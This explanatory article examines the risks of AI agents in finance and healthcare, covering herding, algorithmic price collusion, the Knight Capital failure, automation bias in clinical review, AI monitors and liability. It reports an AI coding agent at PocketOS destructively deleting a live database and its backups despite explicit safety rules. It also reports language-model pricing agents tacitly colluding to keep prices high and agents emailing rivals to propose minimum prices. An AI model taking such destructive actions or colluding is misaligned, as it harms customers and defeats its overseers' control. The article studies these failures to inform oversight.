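A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, seems to contradict the rest. CIO Dive reports that it found agents at 62% of financial firms, 93% of which gave them autonomy. Different definitions of autonomy probably explain much of the gap. An agent that sorts invoices by a fixed rule could count as autonomous in one survey and as rule-following in another.

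### Invoices, payments, loans and trades

"Financial operations" covers work with very different risks. When an agent matches invoices, it compares what a company ordered, what arrived and what the supplier is charging for. If a hospital ordered 133 vials at $50 each and received 130, but the invoice lists 133, the agent should query the $150 charged for the three missing vials. If it misses the error, the hospital can usually claim the money back next month, and no other company is affected.

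A payment is harder to undo, because a fraudster may withdraw the money before anyone notices. In *Agents of change*, a June 2026 speech, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said that consumers and merchants had so far mostly used agents for recommendations, with people still making the purchase. Technology firms and payment system operators are now trying to automate the purchase too.

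Mistakes in lending take longer to appear. A borrower who should not have got a loan may default a year later, while a lender may never learn that someone it refused would have repaid. An agent that learns only from the loans it granted can therefore keep refusing creditworthy applicants and still report a low default rate. If many lenders use the same model, those applicants may be unable to borrow elsewhere.

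Trading gives the fastest feedback, but each trade changes the price everyone else sees. Banks and funds have used programs to place orders for decades, and one of the best-documented trading failures came from software much simpler than today's AI. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater still do not let AI decide on its own what to buy or sell, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of Financial Times reporting.

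### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of an error in the program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The order that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued against Knight in October 2013 describes how it happened:

1. Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the part that told the program when an order was complete, and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.
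2. In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would begin on 1 August. The new code reused the signal that had once switched on Power Peg.
3. A technician copied the new code to seven of eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.
4. On the morning of 1 August, before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not act on them.
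5. When trading began, the eighth server read the signal as an instruction to run Power Peg. It kept sending orders to the market because it could no longer tell when customers' orders were complete.
6. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Those servers then began to run Power Peg too.

In 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades, and the firm lost about $10 million a minute. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

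Knight had a $2 million limit on what the account that collected these trades could hold, but had not connected the limit to software that could stop orders. At that morning's average rate, the account would have passed the limit in less than a second. No supervisor could have reacted in time, but an automatic block could have kept the loss small.

In 2010 the SEC adopted a rule requiring brokers to block orders above preset limits, and Knight was the first firm punished under it. Knight paid $12 million and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. In 2014 the SEC adopted Regulation SCI, which makes exchanges and other important market systems test changes and report failures, though it does not cover most brokers. Since 2018, EU rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once.

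These controls suit a failure inside one firm, such as Knight's malfunctioning program. A hard limit would contain the damage whatever the cause, including a language-model agent misreading a signal. But these controls do much less when every program works as intended.

### How obedient agents can crash a market

Suppose ten funds each use an agent with the same sensible policy: if a share has fallen 5% since the morning, sell $100 million of it to limit the loss. Each sale lowers the price by another half a percentage point. If bad news pushes the share down 5%, all ten agents sell and the fall reaches 10%. A test of any one agent would show only a harmless half-point effect.

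If the funds had chosen different triggers, from 5% to 14% in one-point steps, only the first agent would have sold, and the fall would have stopped at 5.5%. But if each sale lowered the price by a full point, each would trigger the next, and the fall would reach 15%, the same as with a shared trigger. The sales would at least happen one after another, which leaves more time to halt trading.

Something similar happened in the flash crash of 6 May 2010. According to the joint report by the SEC and the US futures regulator, a fund company used a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Fast-trading firms began passing contracts back and forth, which raised the volume, so the program followed its instructions and sold faster as prices fell. The regulators concluded that high trading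 volume is not a reliable sign that a market has plenty of willing buyers and sellers. The program was not the only cause, and US authorities later charged a London trader with contributing to the crash by placing orders he meant to cancel.

Agents may also react together because they depend on the same suppliers. In the UK survey, the three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of the relationships firms reported, and the three largest suppliers of access to AI models accounted for 54%, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Only a minority of firms had tested a plan for leaving a provider. If one of those providers updates a model, many firms' agents could change how they interpret news at the same time.

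Buying from different providers would reduce this risk but not remove it. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a warning from industry members that speed, autonomy and shared dependencies can lead to correlated failures between firms even when their models differ. In the example of the ten funds, the shared policy caused the crash, and it could have done so even if each fund had run it on a different model.

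### Do language models follow the herd?

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), US Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee tested whether language models copy other traders. They repeated a well-known laboratory experiment with models in place of people. Each trader gets a private clue about an asset's value, sees what earlier traders did, and then buys, sells or does nothing. A trader who ignores a good clue and copies the others is herding.

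The models relied on their own clues more than people had and so herded less, which is encouraging for anyone who worries about bubbles. But Hansen and Lee could induce herding in situations where copying others was the profitable choice by explicitly guiding the models to maximise profit, which is much the same goal a trading firm would give its agents.

The experiment also gives each trader a separate clue. In a real market, agents built on the same model may read the same headline, reach the same conclusion and all sell at once without looking at each other's trades, which would not be herding in the experiment's sense.

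A standard formula shows how much this matters. If *n* firms' daily orders each have standard deviation σ, and every pair of firms has correlation ρ, the standard deviation of their combined orders is

σ_total = σ√(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

If 20 firms each place orders with a standard deviation of $10 million, their combined orders have a standard deviation of about $45 million when the orders are uncorrelated, $76 million when the correlation between firms is 0.1, and $145 million when it is 0.5. Each firm's own orders look the same in all three cases, so its risk managers would see nothing unusual. Only someone who can see all the firms' orders could measure the correlation.

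The Bank of England is trying to study this before agents trade widely. Breeden said it was working with the Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub and Germany's central bank on experimental simulations that could show which features of an agent's design drive herding. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) describes Project Logos, a collaboration with the same hub in which AI agents act as portfolio managers in simulated markets, but gives no results. A useful result would be an estimate of how the correlation changes when agents share a model, instructions or a news source, because each would need a different remedy.

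### High prices without an agreement

Agents can also harm a market by keeping prices too stable. In the vending-machine contests, agents emailed each other to propose minimum prices, and investigators could find those proposals in the emails. Economists have shown that pricing programs can reach similar results without exchanging messages.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), had two simple learning programs sell competing products in a simulated market. In each round, both programs set a price, saw the other's price and learned from the profit. The researchers measured how far profits rose from the competitive level towards the level the sellers would reach if they acted as one monopoly:

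Δ = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

In their standard market, a unit costs 1 to make, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price is about 1.92. The programs typically ended with Δ between 70% and 90%. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own, and both then gradually raised prices again, which made undercutting unprofitable. However, the programs usually needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, which is too long for any real shop to spend experimenting.

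Language models may not need practice to collude. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer gave each of two sellers its own copy of GPT-4. Each agent received recent prices and its own sales and profits, wrote notes to itself, and set the next price. The agents could not communicate, and their instructions did not mention collusion. The researchers tested two sets of instructions, running 21 games of 300 rounds with each.

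The researchers tested two sets of instructions, both directing the agent to maximise long-run profit. The first included a warning not to do anything that would undermine profitability, and the second included a reminder that pricing below the competitor would usually increase sales. Prices ended above the competitive level with both sets, but were clearly higher with the first. From the agents' notes and further tests, the researchers concluded that the agents kept prices up partly to avoid starting a price war.

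This is a serious problem for companies that think they only set policy. A manager could write "do not undermine profitability" without thinking about competitors, and customers would pay more. The experiment had only two sellers, both using the same model in a stable market, and GPT-4 is now old, so the size of the effect in a real market is unknown.

Some evidence comes from real prices at German petrol stations, which Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied after pricing software became widely available in 2017. In areas with two or three competing stations, profit margins rose only if all of them appeared to have adopted the software. The researchers had to infer adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices, so they may have misclassified some. Still, if the software had only made each station better at forecasting demand, one would expect margins to rise even at a station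 whose competitors had not adopted it.

The same could happen with loan rates or insurance premiums. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulated share trading by learning programs that each had private information. The programs learned to trade on it less aggressively, which kept their profits high and left prices less informative for everyone else. Sometimes they did this because aggressive trading would have provoked retaliation. Other times they had all learned the same mistake, so even programs too simple to retaliate could produce the result.

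Competition law generally forbids agreements to fix prices but allows a seller to respond independently to what its rivals charge. It is unclear how the law should treat two agents that settle on high prices without ever having contact. A lender could test for this by running its pricing agent against a copy in a simulated market where it knows the competitive price. If the agents settle well above that price, the lender should change the agent's objective or instructions before using it with real customers.

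### The proposal for market-wide stops

Breeden accepted that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but said this "could change quickly". If agents respond the same way to the same triggers, they could make a bad day in the markets worse. Regulators therefore have to ask whether the financial system can observe and contain what agents do together, as well as whether each firm uses its models well. She also said relying on a human in the loop for every agent action is unlikely to be realistic.

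She suggested that regulators explore whether agents' objectives could include public goals, and whether markets need an emergency mechanism, such as a circuit breaker, to restrict or halt all trading when malfunctioning AI sets off a crash. She raised these as research questions, and there was not yet a plan for new rules.

Markets already have stops that apply regardless of who or what is trading. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 normally halts share trading for 15 minutes, as does a 13% fall, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. The 7% stop took effect four times in March 2020. However, a stop in one market can leave people selling in another. In the flash crash, an automatic five-second pause in the futures market was enough for prices there to steady, but trading in individual shares continued, and some briefly changed hands for a penny.

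A stop can also cause the selling it is meant to prevent. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall and a full closure after 7%. Both took effect on two of the first four trading days, and regulators then suspended the scheme. Critics argued that investors had rushed to sell before a halt stopped trading. In the example of the ten funds, an agent that knew about a 7% stop might move its own trigger from 5% to 4%.

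Stopping only AI agents would be more precise, but an exchange would have to know which orders came from agents. The stop would also remove agents that were buying, which could make a fall in prices worse if they had become the market's main buyers. It seems better to begin with a stop for all traders, which exchanges know how to run, and to require each firm to be able to shut down its own agents separately.

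In November, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the whole financial system, took a similar view. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) stated that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to align and control "both individual agents and multi-agent dynamics", and that common technologies and providers were tying the financial system more closely together. Business Quarter reports that the committee considered the use of agents in systemically important functions still limited, and wanted safeguards to grow with agents' authority. The foreword to the European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) also names heavy reliance on a small group of providers as a risk.

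The committee's concerns include ordinary savings. Suppose 300,000 customers of a bank each let an agent move £5,000 to whichever account pays the most interest. People usually take months to respond to a better rate, if they respond at all. If the agents check every hour and a competitor raises its rate, £1.5 billion could leave the bank within hours. Even a solvent bank could run short of cash this way, although each agent had served its customer well. Some institutions have restricted outside agents' access to customer accounts, which slows withdrawals but also protects banks that pay poor rates.

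### Are the existing rules enough?

Many regulators and firms think finance doesn't need new rules for agents, at least for now. The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told a parliamentary committee in October 2026 that the regulator's priority was to use its existing powers fully. *The Mills Review*, the FCA's look ahead to AI in retail finance, warned against rushing to write rules. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reported that most participants from banks and insurers saw no need yet for detailed AI-specific rules.

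Their case is reasonable, because current rules mostly require results, such as adequate controls and fair treatment of customers, and apply whether a person, a script or an agent does the work. Existing law also makes senior managers answer for what happens in their area. Detailed rules about today's agents could be out of date within a year. Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Financial Policy Committee, argued in November that delegation and its risks are old problems, and Legal 500 reports that he called for governance and transparency without advocating new regulation. But he also warned that trading agents could collude, increase volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026).

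The existing rules would help most against another failure like Knight Capital's, provided that firms follow them, which is in some doubt. DIGIT reports that 94% of the firms in the full UK survey had a company-wide AI policy or set of principles, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews. According to 凤凰网, just 24% said they understood their suppliers' AI systems in depth. More enforcement would address these gaps better than another rule would.

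The argument is weaker for failures that no single firm causes. In the example of the ten funds, every firm could show that its agent obeyed a sensible limit, and a supervisor inspecting the firms one at a time would find nothing to correct. The Mills Review itself says that as firms and consumers delegate more, the risk moves from harm within one firm towards harm across the system. Breeden doubts that frameworks designed without autonomous agents in mind will remain sufficient.

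Regulators could learn more without writing detailed rules. The FCA has already said that firms must report significant AI failures and near-misses, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). Near-misses across several firms on the same day would be an early sign that their agents share a weakness. The Bank could also ask the largest trading firms for copies of their agents, give every agent the same bad news in a simulated market, and compare their combined sales with what buyers could normally absorb. Firms would object to revealing their strategies, so the Bank might have to run the test on its own computers and publish only the totals. The test would be easiest to arrange while only a few firms let agents trade.

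## Can people who only set policy catch failures in time?

Firms share Breeden's doubt that a person can approve every agent action. Jakubowski reported in February 2026 that firms had told the Bank of England that keeping a human in the loop is becoming unworkable as they use more AI. A company can instead have someone watch the agent and step in when needed, or audit a sample of its work afterwards. People who only set policy would rely mainly on audits and on whatever the agent escalates.

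### Four hours for 300 recommendations

Suppose an agent recommends 300 repeat prescriptions each morning and one pharmacist has four hours to approve them. That leaves 48 seconds for each. If 2% of the recommendations are wrong and the pharmacist catches 60% of the errors, the number that get through is

300 × 0.02 × (1 − 0.60) = 2.4

Between two and three bad prescriptions therefore reach patients each morning, or about 600 over 250 working days. The pharmacist's review is useful, because without it there would be 1,500. But the hospital may think it is much safer than this because a pharmacist approves every prescription. Spending three minutes on each prescription would take 15 hours of work every morning, which would require nearly four pharmacists.

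The pharmacist could also spend the four hours watching or auditing. When watching, the pharmacist lets prescriptions go out and looks into the 40 that seem oddest. Assume that these 40 include half of the errors, that six minutes each is enough to catch 90% of those, and that patients have not yet collected their tablets. When auditing, the pharmacist checks 30 random cases the next day and again catches 90% of the errors among them.

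| Arrangement | Cases checked | Time for each | Errors stopped | Errors that reach patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | 300 | 48 seconds | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Watch and intervene | 40 | 6 minutes | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Audit a sample | 30 | 8 minutes | 0 | 6 |

Only the audit gives a fair estimate of the agent's overall error rate, despite looking useless in this table, because the pharmacist picks cases at random and has time to read them. It also helps catch errors that repeat. If the six daily errors all come from one misread laboratory format, the audit has a 94% chance of finding at least one within five mornings, by which time about 30 wrong prescriptions have gone out. A hospital could accept that delay for orders of dressings, but not for blood thinners. Utah's pilot would allow some of the same delay, since it would end with physicians reviewing 5–10% of renewals.

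### How often do doctors reject wrong advice?

The 60% catch rate is an assumption, and *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's wrong advice, could make the real figure lower. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a language model's answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. One group got the recommendations unaltered, while the other got recommendations with errors that the researchers had planted in three of the six cases.

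Physicians offered sound advice averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those offered flawed advice. The gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. These scores cover all six cases, but only three contained wrong advice. If the errors did not affect the other three, the loss on the affected cases was about 28 points. About 70% of participants in each group consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician, so some physicians never saw the bad advice. The physicians also had more than 12 minutes for each case, about 15 times as long as the pharmacist.

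The trial had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show whether bad advice is worse than none. A simulated study of 223 health professionals, described in the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, suggests that it is. Correct AI support made participants much more likely to decide accurately, but incorrect support made them less accurate than they were on their own.

Experience gives some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, another review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very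 experienced ones. The researchers made up the suggestions, and no hospital should use a system that is wrong 30% of the time. But an agent that is wrong only 2% of the time would give people even less reason to stay alert.

The pharmacist's job is closer to approving AI-drafted replies to patients. In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, physicians reviewing such replies missed two-thirds of the erroneous drafts on average, according to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* At that rate, the pharmacist would miss four of the six errors each morning.

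Review can work much better than this. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, cites a study in which human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. However, in a separate simulation, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, so 300 drafts would take more than 22 hours. A clinician checking a note may also remember what the patient said, whereas the pharmacist often has only the record that the agent used.

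The problem seems to extend beyond medicine. The IBM article *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) cites a study in which managers reviewed documents less carefully if they believed an "AI employee" had produced them.

### Cigna's denials took 1.2 seconds each

Automation bias affects people who are trying to review, but a company can also arrange the work so that people hardly review at all. Over two months in 2022, doctors at the US health insurer Cigna denied more than 300,000 payment requests, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal records described in a 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum.

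Cigna's system, PxDx, was far simpler than an AI agent. For each test or procedure, it checked whether the patient's diagnosis was on a list the company considered acceptable. If not, the system marked the claim for denial, and a doctor signed the denials in batches. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor said. The doctors received monthly scorecards showing how many cases they had cleared.

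At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. Even at the pharmacist's 48 seconds each, they would have taken 4,000 hours. In the earlier formula for when a review is worthwhile, *d* is the share of errors a reviewer would catch. If nobody opens the patient's file, *d* is close to zero, and the signature adds almost no safety, however well qualified the doctor is.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to pay claims for routine screenings faster, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said that the reviews do not deny anyone care because they happen after treatment, but declined to give further details. Former Cigna doctors told the reporters that the figures in the records were denials, and a former executive who helped create PxDx said that no doctor or nurse reviewed the cases.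 The Hospitalist reported that Cigna members sued in California in 2023, alleging that the company had broken a state rule requiring a thorough, fair and objective review.

Appeals did little to make up for the missing review. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that confirmed one patient's vitamin D deficiency, which his doctor had suspected. The patient, himself a physician, won only when an outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test. Cigna expected 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial. If people with wrongful denials appeal at the same rate, 19 out of 20 wrongful denials go undiscovered. An organisation that counts only complaints could therefore greatly overestimate its agents' accuracy.

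### Does skill fade when machines do the work?

Even a reviewer with enough time needs the skill to recognise an error. The best-known evidence that AI can erode that skill is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Four Polish clinics introduced software that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared how often doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after.

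Working without AI, the 19 doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the software arrived and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years' experience. With the software on, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations. A study that began after the software arrived would have reported an improvement from 22.4% to 25.3%, although the doctors had done better before they had any AI.

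This was an observational study, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the fall. A heavier workload is the most worrying possibility. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors in a hurry may withdraw the camera faster and miss more, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on withdrawal times. They adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but Zhou (2025) warns in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that other differences between the two groups probably remain. Zhou also notes that the doctors' detection rate was low by American standards, so doctors elsewhere may respond differently.

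Three months also seems short for a doctor to lose a skill built over decades. Romańczyk told Rogelberg (2025) that the result surprised him, and he speculated that the doctors had come to rely too much on AI. They may have stopped searching as hard, which would be easier to reverse than a real loss of skill. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, so the harm to patients is uncertain too. A better study would include clinics that took on as many extra patients but never used the software.

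Loss of skill matters most for people whom the agent calls in only for exceptions. Suppose the agent now handles 285 of the 300 prescriptions alone and escalates 15. The pharmacist gets a twentieth of the former practice, all of it on difficult cases. Without regularly seeing ordinary prescriptions, the pharmacist may also find it harder to tell what is unusual about the escalated ones. A newly qualified pharmacist would never have built up experience with ordinary prescriptions.

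*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, describes an "out-of-the-loop" problem, in which clinicians become less able to detect and respond to a system's errors. It found that the studies rarely discussed the problem and had not tracked it systematically over time. A hospital could reduce the risk by having its pharmacists handle some ordinary requests each week without seeing the agent's recommendation. This would also show how often the pharmacists and the agent disagree.

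### Nine seconds at PocketOS

Skill and attention don't help if the harm is done before anyone can react. On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment and tried to fix a problem by deleting a storage volume, which turned out to hold the live data and its backups. The founder, Jeremy Crane, had given the agent explicit safety rules. Aquino reports that he was at his computer at the time and that the deletion took nine seconds.

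Car-rental companies lost access to their reservations and records of new customers. More than 30 hours later, PocketOS was working from an old backup with large gaps, and its infrastructure provider, Railway, still couldn't say clearly whether it could recover the rest, according to Botcrawl. Railway recovered the data within days, so the permanent loss was much smaller than it first appeared. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that Railway had carried out such deletions immediately, with no way to undo them, and has now extended its 48-hour delay to cover them.

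That delay gives people about 19,000 times as long to intervene. It helps Crane more than closer monitoring would, because he could notice the deletion the next day and still cancel it. It also doesn't depend on the agent obeying an instruction.

A simple estimate of the harm from a runaway agent is

harm before the stop = harm per second × (seconds to notice + seconds to decide + seconds to stop)

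If a faulty purchasing agent places a $4,000 order every second and a buyer takes a minute to notice and stop it, the hospital has ordered $240,000 of goods. Training might get the buyer down to 30 seconds and halve that total. Limiting the agent to one order a minute would cut it to $4,000 or $8,000 and hardly inconvenience the hospital. For fast agents, slowing irreversible actions therefore seems better than getting people to react faster. Knight Capital's unconnected limit supports the same conclusion.

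### Escalations that are easy to check

For slower decisions, companies can make the reviewer's work easier by having agents give the facts that caused an escalation. When escalating a prescription renewal, an agent might write, "The last kidney test was 14 months ago, the clinic requires one within 12, and the patient reports dizziness." This is more useful than "low risk, recommend renewal," which encourages the pharmacist to agree. The agent should also link to the test result so that the pharmacist can confirm it belongs to the right patient.

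More explanation doesn't always help, though. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check. It also reports that showing the AI's reasons doesn't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong advice. A short list of facts that the pharmacist can verify in a minute is probably safer than a fluent argument.

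*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of one remedy. In the trial, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers had planted serious errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families.

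Physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That gain is about half the loss in the Pakistani trial, but the comparison is rough because the two trials used different models. The physicians saw the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so their separate effects are unknown. Half of the cases contained errors. Where errors are rarer, the light would be green more often, and a light that is almost always green might soon lose its effect.

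### An AI monitor, and how to test it

A hospital could also let an AI monitor choose which cases the pharmacist reads. Suppose the monitor flags 80% of the agent's errors and wrongly flags 5% of its correct recommendations. It would flag about 20 of the 300 recommendations, so the pharmacist could spend 12 minutes on each. If the pharmacist then caught 90% of the flagged errors, about 1.7 errors would reach patients each morning, compared with 2.4 when the pharmacist reviews all 300.

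However, no person would look at the other 280. If the monitor flagged only half of the errors, about 3.3 would get through, and the hospital would have been better off with the hurried pharmacist. A monitor built on the same language model as the agent might misread the same laboratory report and miss the agent's error. The pharmacist should also check a random sample of the cases that the monitor passes.

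Planting known errors would show how well the monitor and the pharmacist perform. Weber and Taneja recommend this check on reviewers, and airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. If the hospital planted five wrong recommendations each morning for 20 mornings and the pharmacist caught 60 of the 100, the catch rate would be 60%, give or take about 10 percentage points.

The hospital could then estimate how many real errors the pharmacist had missed. If the pharmacist also found 72 real errors that month, the true total was probably about 72 / 0.6 = 120, and 48 had reached patients. The estimate holds only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. Planting obviously wrong doses would make the pharmacist look better than planting missing kidney tests would. The hospital also needs software that removes any planted error the pharmacist approves before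 it reaches a pharmacy.

### Starting small, stopping and undoing

Staged release limits how many people an unnoticed error can affect. Suppose a new version of the agent makes mistakes in 2% of cases. If it handles 30 prescriptions each morning for five days while the old version handles the rest, the pharmacist can read all 150 carefully. There is a 95% chance that at least one contains an error, and about three patients are at risk, compared with 30 in a full release. This assumes that the pharmacist can recognise a mistake from the record. If the harm appears only after months, the trial week won't reveal it, and the hospital would need to follow up the first patients before expanding.

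The hospital needs to be able to stop the agent and undo its work, and it should practise both. A drill would show how long the agent keeps acting after someone presses stop, and whether it leaves orders half finished. To test a rollback, staff would restore yesterday's records on a separate system and check that they are complete. At PocketOS, such a test might have shown that deleting the data would also delete the backups. Rollbacks can also make a failure worse, as Knight Capital's did.

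Being able to stop an agent is useful only if people can manage without it. Without the agent, the hospital's staff must handle 300 prescriptions themselves, which takes 15 hours at three minutes each. If the hospital has kept only one pharmacist, a manager who suspects a fault at nine in the morning has to choose between letting the agent continue and leaving most patients without their tablets. The hospital could find out in advance whether its staff can cope by switching the agent off for a morning every few months and counting how many requests they complete and how many mistakes they make.

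## Who answers when an agent causes harm?

To get compensation, people harmed by a faulty agent usually have to prove that somebody owed them a duty of care, acted carelessly and so caused a loss that the law recognises. The possible defendants are whoever set the policy, the organisation that uses the agent, the company that supplied it, the developer of its language model and the person who reviews its work.

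### A renewal that should have been an emergency

Suppose a patient asks an American clinic to renew her prescription for apixaban, a blood thinner. When the clinic's AI agent interviews her, she mentions stomach pain and black stools, which can be signs of internal bleeding. The agent renews the prescription for 90 days under a physician's name. Ten days later, she is in the hospital with a bleeding ulcer.

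Her claim against the clinic is the most promising. The clinic owes her a duty of care whether it uses staff or software, and a careful clinician would have acted on the black stools. Causation is harder to prove, because if she still had two weeks of tablets at home, she would have taken the same drug without the renewal. Her lawyer would have to argue instead that the clinic should have told her to get urgent care, and that this would have prevented the worst of the bleeding.

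The physician whose name is on the prescription may never have seen the patient's renewal request. A malpractice claim normally requires a doctor–patient relationship, and the physician could deny that one existed. If the physician did approve the renewal but the agent's summary left out the black stools, the approval may have been reasonable. The patient would then have to blame the clinic for arranging the review badly.

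The policy-setter might be the medical director who decided what the agent should ask. Suing the director adds little, because the clinic would normally pay for an employee's carelessness. But the written policy is useful evidence. If it required the agent to escalate any sign of bleeding, the agent broke it. If it didn't, the patient can argue that the policy itself was careless.

The patient could also sue the supplier, claiming that the agent was a defective product. Most US states hold sellers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, but courts disagree about whether software is a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character Technologies over its chatbot, but that was an early ruling in one case. The patient may also have to show that a safer design was feasible.

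Suppose experts repeat her interview 100 times and the agent escalates it 97 times. She will say that the three failures prove a defect. The supplier will reply that no product is perfect and that doctors miss more than three in 100. A doctor who missed her symptoms could not use that defence, because a court would judge the care she received rather than the doctor's average record. The same mistake could therefore count as negligence by a doctor but not as a defect in software.

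The supplier might also try a defence that drug manufacturers use. Under the "learned intermediary" doctrine, a manufacturer generally meets its duty to warn patients by warning the prescriber. Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, argue that the doctrine works differently when AI supports a clinician than when it advises patients directly. Having warned the clinic's physicians seems a poor defence if the supplier designed the agent to work without them.

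The model developer is the hardest party for a patient to hold liable. It sold a general-purpose model, and other companies added the instructions, the tools and the medical records. The patient would have to show that the fault lay in the model itself, in the version that ran on the day she was harmed. If the developer has since withdrawn that version, her experts may be unable to test it.

### A payment to the wrong plumber

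Suppose a British customer lets her bank's agent pay her plumber's invoices, up to £5,000 each. A forged email says the plumber has changed banks. The agent sends £4,800 to the new account, and a fraudster empties it.

UK banks must normally refund payments that the customer did not authorise, so she may not need to prove that anyone was careless. The dispute would be about what she authorised. She will say that she allowed payments to her plumber, while the bank may say that she allowed the agent to read invoices and act on them. If the payment counts as authorised, she could turn to rules in force since October 2024, which require banks to reimburse many victims of payment scams. But regulators wrote those rules for people deceived by fraudsters, and here the fraudster deceived an agent.

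| Who might answer | What someone must prove | Where the proof may fail |
|---|---|---|
| The bank, to the customer | The payment fell outside her permission, or the scam rules cover it | She never specified which account the agent could pay |
| The bank manager who set the agent's limits, to the regulator | The manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach of the rules | The agent had passed sensible tests |
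| The supplier, to the bank | The agent fell short of what the contract promised | The contract may exclude fraud or cap damages |
| The model developer, to the supplier | The model fell short of the developer's promises | The developer may never have promised that the model would recognise a forged email |
| The employee who reviewed the payment, to the bank | The employee ignored a procedure | The screen showed a familiar name and an amount below the limit |

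An expert examination of the agent could easily cost more than £4,800. For losses of this size, a default rule about who pays matters more than a theory of fault. A refund rule also gives the bank a reason to make the agent check new account details, because the bank bears the loss if the agent doesn't.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a *responsibility gap*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

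1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if that person can predict and control its behaviour well enough.
2. With ordinary machines, the manufacturer or the operator has that control.
3. A machine that learns during use can come to behave in ways that neither of them could predict or control.
4. Nobody can therefore fairly be held responsible for some of what it does, and society must either stop using such machines or accept the gap.

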